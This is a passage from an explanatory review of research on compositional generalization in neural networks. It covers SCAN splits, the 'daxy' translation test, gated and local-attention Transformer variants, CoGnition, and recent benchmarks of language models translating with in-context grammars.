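| Split | Basic Transformer, errors | Meta-learning, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| Around-right | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| Opposite-right | 100.00% | 0.06% |

Both networks used standard Transformer components and had about the same number of parameters, so the architecture doesn't make failure on these splits unavoidable. But the shuffling also changed the test. In some episodes "jump" replaced "walk" and appeared in longer commands, and "right" replaced "left" after "around". These episodes gave the network evidence that the words are interchangeable, which it has to infer in the original splits. The copied vocabulary in Jiang and colleagues' experiments provided similar evidence.

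The method did not help with length, where the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new problem resembles the training problems, even if the individual commands are new. They still present their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network can be as systematic as people if its training rewards combining words. Baroni was less optimistic in 2019, when he had only seen networks generalize without systematic rules.

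### SCAN in 2025 and 2026

Small Transformers with ordinary training still fail the jump split. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) report that a plain Transformer reached 0.40% accuracy on the jump split and 13.58% on the length split.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, varied when in training to apply weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero. On another task that required new combinations, accuracy varied from about 15% to 93% depending on the timing. On SCAN's jump split, a very small two-layer Transformer got no complete answers right under any of the four weight-decay schedules, although about half of its individual actions were correct.

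Noviello and colleagues' own system scored above 99% on every split they tested. It combines a small Transformer with a separate module that stores and applies explicit rules. The Transformer trains on randomly generated grammars, receives SCAN's rules as part of its input, and breaks a command down one step at a time. When they introduced small errors into the rules, accuracy on the full dataset fell from 99.59% to 0.065%. The system therefore applies rules to new commands very well, but unlike the networks in the original experiments, its Transformer doesn't have to discover them from SCAN's training commands.

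Some splits remain hard for pretrained language models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the length and turn-left splits. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 11.9% and 18.4% on length, and 69.0% and 78.1% on turn-left. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their complete answers, raised the length scores to at most 23.4% and 22.7%, and the turn-left scores by at most 2.5 points. Both models still scored lower on turn-left than the much smaller LSTM of 2018. Fu and Liu did not test jump or around-right, and their models are far smaller and older than the leading ones of 2026.

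A perfect score from a pretrained model would mean something different from a perfect score in 2018. The jump and around-right splits work only if the experimenter controls which word combinations the learner has seen. A pretrained language model has seen "jump", "around" and "right" in many sentences before it sees any SCAN commands. It has learned that "jump" is a verb and that left and right are opposite directions, and its training text may include SCAN, which has been public since 2018. The experimenter can still withhold examples of the action sequences, but no longer controls what the model has learned about the words. A good score would show that the model can use what it learned in pretraining, but wouldn't show that it could have learned the same things from the split alone.

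The same applies to models that receive instructions or examples in a prompt without further training. Invented words would restore some of the control. Lake and Baroni used them with human participants in the 2023 paper, and its supplement describes preliminary tests of OpenAI models on the same kind of task. They concluded that systematicity was still a challenge for models such as GPT-4, or at least an open question. That judgment is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

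## Whether the failure appears in translation

SCAN is far simpler than any natural language, so a network could fail on it and still translate well. Lake and Baroni ended their 2018 paper with a small experiment on this point. They taught a network a made-up adjective, "daxy", from a single English–French sentence pair and tested whether it could translate the word in other sentences.

### The "daxy" test

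Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 short sentence pairs whose English side begins with a phrase such as "I am" or "they are". They then added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". Nine sentences combine the subject "I", "you" or "he" with "daxy", "not daxy" or "very daxy". The network had trained on one of these, "I am daxy", and had to translate the other eight.

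The network translated only one of the eight sentences correctly (12.5%), "he is daxy". The constructions were familiar, having appeared with an average of 22 different predicates each. With "tired" in place of "daxy", the network translated all eight sentences correctly, although only one of them was in its training data. "Tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions.

This test is fairer than the jump split in one respect, because "I am daxy" puts the new word where adjectives often appear, which gives the network some evidence of what kind of word it is. The evidence is incomplete because a name can also follow "I am", as in "I am Paul", but names don't normally follow "very".

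Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with a different training procedure and got much better results. They updated the network on small batches of sentences and kept the version that did best on held-out validation examples (early stopping). The table shows the accuracy of their GRU with attention, averaged over three runs.

| Word | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| "daxy" | 70.8% | 54.2% |
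| "tired" | 62.5% | 33.3% |

An LSTM with attention reached 75.0% on "daxy" into French, so the training procedure probably matters more here than the type of recurrent network.

In 2018, the reason to think that new words were the problem was the contrast between one correct answer for "daxy" and eight for "tired". In the later experiment, the GRU did slightly worse on the familiar word "tired" than on "daxy", so its errors probably have some other source. The scoring could explain some of them. "You are" can be "tu es" or "vous êtes" in French, but Lake and Baroni's list of correct answers contains only "tu es". If only the listed answer counts, a network loses credit for "vous êtes daxiste", which is also a correct translation.

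Eight sentences can show that a network sometimes fails at something a beginner in French would find easy, but not how often it fails. Even if they were a random sample, one correct answer out of eight would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from under 1% to about 53% (95% confidence interval). The eight results also aren't independent, because a network that can't combine "very" with a new word gets three of the sentences wrong. Lake and Baroni called the experiment a proof of concept.

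### Making a Transformer more like a convolutional network

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether a network modified to do better on SCAN would also translate better, as it should if SCAN measures an ability that matters for translation. They added a gate and a limited window to the Transformer. Both are features of the convolutional network, which had done much better on the jump split.

The gate controls how much each word takes from the others. In every Transformer layer, self-attention computes a mixture of information from the whole sequence for each word, and the layer adds this mixture to the word's existing vector. Chaabouni and colleagues first multiply the mixture by a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out dropout, the new vector is

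$$x' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(x + \sigma(\beta)\,\mathrm{SelfAttention}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a single number that the network learns for each layer, and LayerNorm rescales the result. In preliminary experiments, $\beta$ often ended up between −2 and −0.5 in the encoder, which multiplies the mixture by 0.12 to 0.38. In the decoder it ended up between 0.2 and 4.5, which gives 0.55 to 0.99. Training had therefore turned down the exchange between input words considerably.

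The other modifications limit attention by distance. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_{ik}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ computed from the two positions, and their product measures how well they match. In the plain Transformer, the added bias $b_{ij}$ is zero.

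Fixed-span attention sets $b_{ij}$ to 0 up to a distance $s$ and to $-\infty$ beyond it. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, words farther away than $s$ get no weight. With $s = 2$, "jump" in "jump opposite left after walk" can attend to "opposite" and "left" but not directly to "after".

A softer version, adapted from Google's T5 language model, learns a bias for each distance up to $s$ and one shared bias in each direction for all greater distances. It can favour nearby words without excluding distant ones. The most drastic version replaces self-attention with convolutions.

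Without the gate, none of the attention changes improved on the plain Transformer, so Chaabouni and colleagues included it in all the variants they tested next. The gate alone raised accuracy on the jump split from 3.4% to 17.2%, and the gate with learned biases raised it to 43.0%, still well short of the convolutional network's 69.2%. The version with convolutions fell from 97.6% to 38.4% on the around-right split, where the original convolutional network had also been weaker than the Transformer. The other variants didn't change significantly on that split.

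Chaabouni and colleagues also examined the learned biases of their most successful network on the jump split. Several attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, were strongly biased toward particular nearby positions. The researchers take this as support for a link between local attention and composition. This evidence is suggestive, but other heads were biased toward distant positions, and the researchers examined only a successful run, so a failed run might have looked the same.

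### Results in translation

On German–English translation, which has plenty of training data, the best SCAN variant scored 34.66 BLEU and the plain Transformer 34.64. The other variants scored 0.3 to 1.2 points lower than the plain Transformer. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore chose the learned-bias variant for their main experiments and put the others in an appendix.

They expected composition to matter more when data is scarce, so they tested Nepali and Sinhala. The learned-bias variant beat the plain Transformer in all four directions, by 0.22 to 0.58 BLEU points. The abstract's improvement of "up to 13.1% BLEU score" is a relative increase, from 4.43 to 5.01 for English to Nepali. All the scores remained very low, between 2.54 and 8.40.

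### A French test modelled on the jump split

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a test that isolates composition, because BLEU doesn't. English adjectives normally come before the noun. In French, some come before it ("nouvelle réponse", new response) and others after it ("réponse spécifique", specific response), depending largely on the adjective.

They filtered a large English–French collection of European Parliament proceedings so that each of eight nouns appeared with only one adjective. Four nouns appeared only with an adjective that follows the noun in French, such as "permanent solution", and four only with one that precedes it, such as "good decision". The adjectives also appeared with many other nouns. About 1.48 million sentence pairs remained for training. The 659 test sentences swap the pairings, so each noun appears with an adjective that goes on the other side of it in French.

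For example, the network had seen "solution" only with "permanent", and had to translate "good solution" as "bonne solution". The plain Transformer wrote "solution adéquate", replacing the adjective with a near-synonym that follows the noun, as "permanente" does. In another sentence it left out "particular" from "particular responsibility". In a third it translated "particular decision" as "mauvaise décision", which means "bad decision", though the paper describes this as a close synonym too.

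COMP, the measure for this test, is the share of translations that contain both the target noun and the target adjective. It ignores word order because whenever the networks produced both words, they put them in the right order. They typically erred by dropping or replacing the adjective. COMP therefore detects the common failures, but it also penalizes some good translations. For example, the learned-bias variant got no credit for translating "particular decision" as "décision précise", which has a reasonable synonym in the correct, untrained position.

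COMP rose from 0.64 for the plain Transformer to 0.73 for the learned-bias variant, a relative gain of 14%, or about 59 more of the 659 sentences. The two networks often failed on different sentences. The learned-bias variant handled 43.3% of the cases that the best plain Transformer got wrong, while the plain Transformer handled 21.5% of the variant's failures.

### Do SCAN scores predict translation scores?

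The argument from SCAN to translation looks weaker when all the variants are compared. Every variant below the first row includes the gate.

| Network | Jump | Nepali to English | Sinhala to English | English to Nepali | English to Sinhala | COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4% | 7.94 | 7.15 | 4.43 | 2.32 | 0.64 |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 7.58 | 7.14 | 4.36 | 2.37 | 0.70 |
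| Convolutions | 25.7% | 7.59 | 7.18 | 4.63 | 2.14 | 0.67 |
| Fixed span | 33.6% | 7.44 | .78 (as printed) | 4.12 | 2.12 | 0.68 |
| Learned biases | 43.0% | 8.40 | 7.41 | 5.01 | 2.54 | 0.73 |

The ".78" is presumably a misprint for 6.78. Fixed-span attention was about ten times as accurate as the plain Transformer on the jump split, but it translated worse than the plain Transformer in all four low-resource directions. The gate and the convolutions also improved jump accuracy several times over but did not consistently improve translation. On COMP, all four variants beat the plain Transformer, but only the learned-bias variant's improvement was statistically significant, and the gate alone came closer to it than fixed-span attention did.

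The claim that SCAN-style improvements carry over to low-resource translation rests on one of four variants. That variant was also the only one that did no worse on German–English, so it may simply be a better translation network. Learned information about distance could help with translation for reasons unrelated to composition. A useful control would be to test the learned biases without the gate on Nepali and Sinhala. This version did not improve SCAN performance, so if it improved translation as much, the gain would not depend on doing better on SCAN.

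The modified networks were also tuned more. For Nepali and Sinhala, the search covered 54 combinations of settings for the learned-bias variant and two for the plain Transformer. Tuning matters a lot at these low scores. Trying two dropout settings gave the plain Transformer 2.32 BLEU on English to Sinhala, compared with a previously published baseline of 1.2, a difference about five times the gain from the modification. But extra tuning can't fully explain the gain, because fixed-span attention had just as many combinations and did worse.

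It is also unclear which data the Nepali and Sinhala scores come from. According to the methods section, Chaabouni and colleagues chose settings on a portion called "devtest" and reported results on a separate test set, but the captions of the results tables call the scores "dev-test". If the captions are right, the researchers used the same data for both, which would favour the networks with more settings to try. This problem does not affect COMP, because they chose its settings on validation data that resembled the training set.

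### Why 64% is not comparable with 3.4%

Chaabouni and colleagues modelled the noun-adjective test on the jump split, but the plain Transformer scored 64% on the noun-adjective test and 3.4% on the jump split. The scoring explains part of this gap, since COMP checks for two words and SCAN requires the entire sequence to be correct. The training data also differ, as "jump" appears in only one command, while a noun such as "solution" appears in real sentences alongside an adjective. Each adjective appears with a range of nouns. The training set is also far more varied than SCAN, and greater variety helped networks on SCAN itself.

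In these respects the French test is closer to the around-right split, which the plain Transformer nearly solved.

It is hard to say how much of the missing 36% is due to composition. A network that had trained on "bonne solution" would also sometimes choose a synonym, so its COMP score would be below 1 too. Having a network trained on the unfiltered text translate the same sentences would give a realistic ceiling, but the paper does not include this comparison.

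Chaabouni and colleagues defend SCAN as a diagnostic. They argue that as translation systems improve, tests that expose specific gaps become more useful for guiding the design of new networks. They also warn against overfitting to SCAN and recommend checking that a change does not harm ordinary translation. Their results support this warning rather well, but they support only the paper's modest claim about SCAN's benefits, that better SCAN generalization can lead to better translation.

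### Larger tests of new combinations

In *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Li, Yin and colleagues criticized the "daxy" test for having only eight sentences and built a much larger one called CoGnition. They trained a Transformer on about 196,000 simple English–Chinese sentence pairs with a vocabulary of 2,000 common English words. They then tested it on 2,160 phrases, such as "the smart lawyer", each placed in five sentences. Nearly all the phrases were new combinations of familiar words.

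Expert translators judged 27.31% of the phrase translations wrong, and 61.62% of the phrases were mistranslated in at least one of their five sentences. If success depended only on the phrase, the two figures would be equal. The network evidently translated many phrases correctly in one sentence but not in another, much as the LSTM could carry out "turn left" in some SCAN commands but not in others.

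Errors depended strongly on word order. Adding an adjective raised the error rate by 2.66 percentage points, but adding a modifier that follows the noun, as in "the dog he liked", raised it by 19.78 points. Chinese puts such a modifier before the noun, so the network had to rearrange the phrase.

*CoGnition* also shows that a mistranslated sentence can still get a high BLEU score. The network translated peanut butter "on the ball" as peanut butter "on the field", and the sentence scored 61.4. The network scored 69.58 overall on a random test set, where new combinations are rare, compared with 48.66 on the new phrases.

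### Whether translation should be compositional

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, question whether SCAN is the right model for language. In SCAN, one can work out each part of a command separately, as in arithmetic, but in natural language the meaning of a part often depends on the words around it. The right translation of "dates" depends on whether the sentence is about fruit or calendars, and translating "raining cats and dogs" word by word produces nonsense.

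They trained English–Dutch Transformers on up to 69 million sentence pairs. Because a sentence can have many correct translations, they measured consistency rather than accuracy. For example, they joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. It often changed. Even replacing "doughnut" with "donut" could alter the rest of the translation, and the networks occasionally translated the word as "ezel" (donkey).

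Not all of these changes were mistakes. Dankers and colleagues examined a sample by hand. In the tests that swapped nouns or sentences, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were rephrasings, and the rest came from ambiguities or formatting. Low consistency therefore overstates the failure to combine words correctly, though 40% is still substantial.

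Networks trained on more data were more consistent, and a larger share of their inconsistencies were harmless rephrasings. This agrees with Chaabouni and colleagues' expectation that composition is a bigger problem when data is scarce. Dankers and colleagues point out that the result is also slightly paradoxical, because the main attraction of compositional rules is that they should let a learner manage with few examples.

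### Translation with language models

In *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*, Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024) compared networks trained from scratch with a pretrained language model, Llama 2. They generated English sentences and Japanese translations by rule, so each sentence had one correct answer. The test sentences used familiar words and structures in new arrangements. For instance, phrases such as "on the table" modified only objects in training but modified subjects in the test, as in "The baby in the room cried".

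| Network | Familiar kinds of sentences | New arrangements | BLEU on new arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.4% | 9.6% | 64.9 |
| Transformer | 99.3% | 48.7% | 84.0 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 80.6% | 95.5 |

Reordering was difficult here too. In Japanese, an adjective stays in front of the noun, but a phrase like "in the room" has to move there from after it. The Transformer got 68.4% right when an adjective modified the subject, but only 11.9% when a phrase of this kind did. Llama 2 scored above 93% on both, though Kumon and colleagues caution that its pretraining data may have included these structures.

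Newly coined words avoid some of this problem. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial translation systems on 100 English sentences containing such words. The systems correctly translated only about 34–47% of the sentences into Chinese. But Lake and Baroni had shown their system what "daxy" meant, and nobody had done this for the new words in *NEO-BENCH*, so a wrong translation could simply be due to an unfamiliar word.

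Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented whole languages for *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They gave a model a grammar and dictionary for two of these languages in its prompt and asked it to translate a sentence from one to the other. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and dropped noticeably once sentences exceeded 20 words.

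Unlike the older networks, GPT-5 did about as well when the target language put the verb last, or the object first, as when the order stayed the same. The models' most common errors were picking the wrong word, making one up or leaving the original untranslated. This suggests that finding the right entry in a long word list was harder for them than applying the rules. GPT-5 also received the rules ready-made, as Noviello and colleagues' Transformer did.

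The drop in accuracy on long sentences is harder to interpret, because Petty and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if every word matched. A model that gets each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would translate about 90% of ten-word sentences perfectly but only about 61% of fifty-word ones. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the model applies the grammar equally well throughout.
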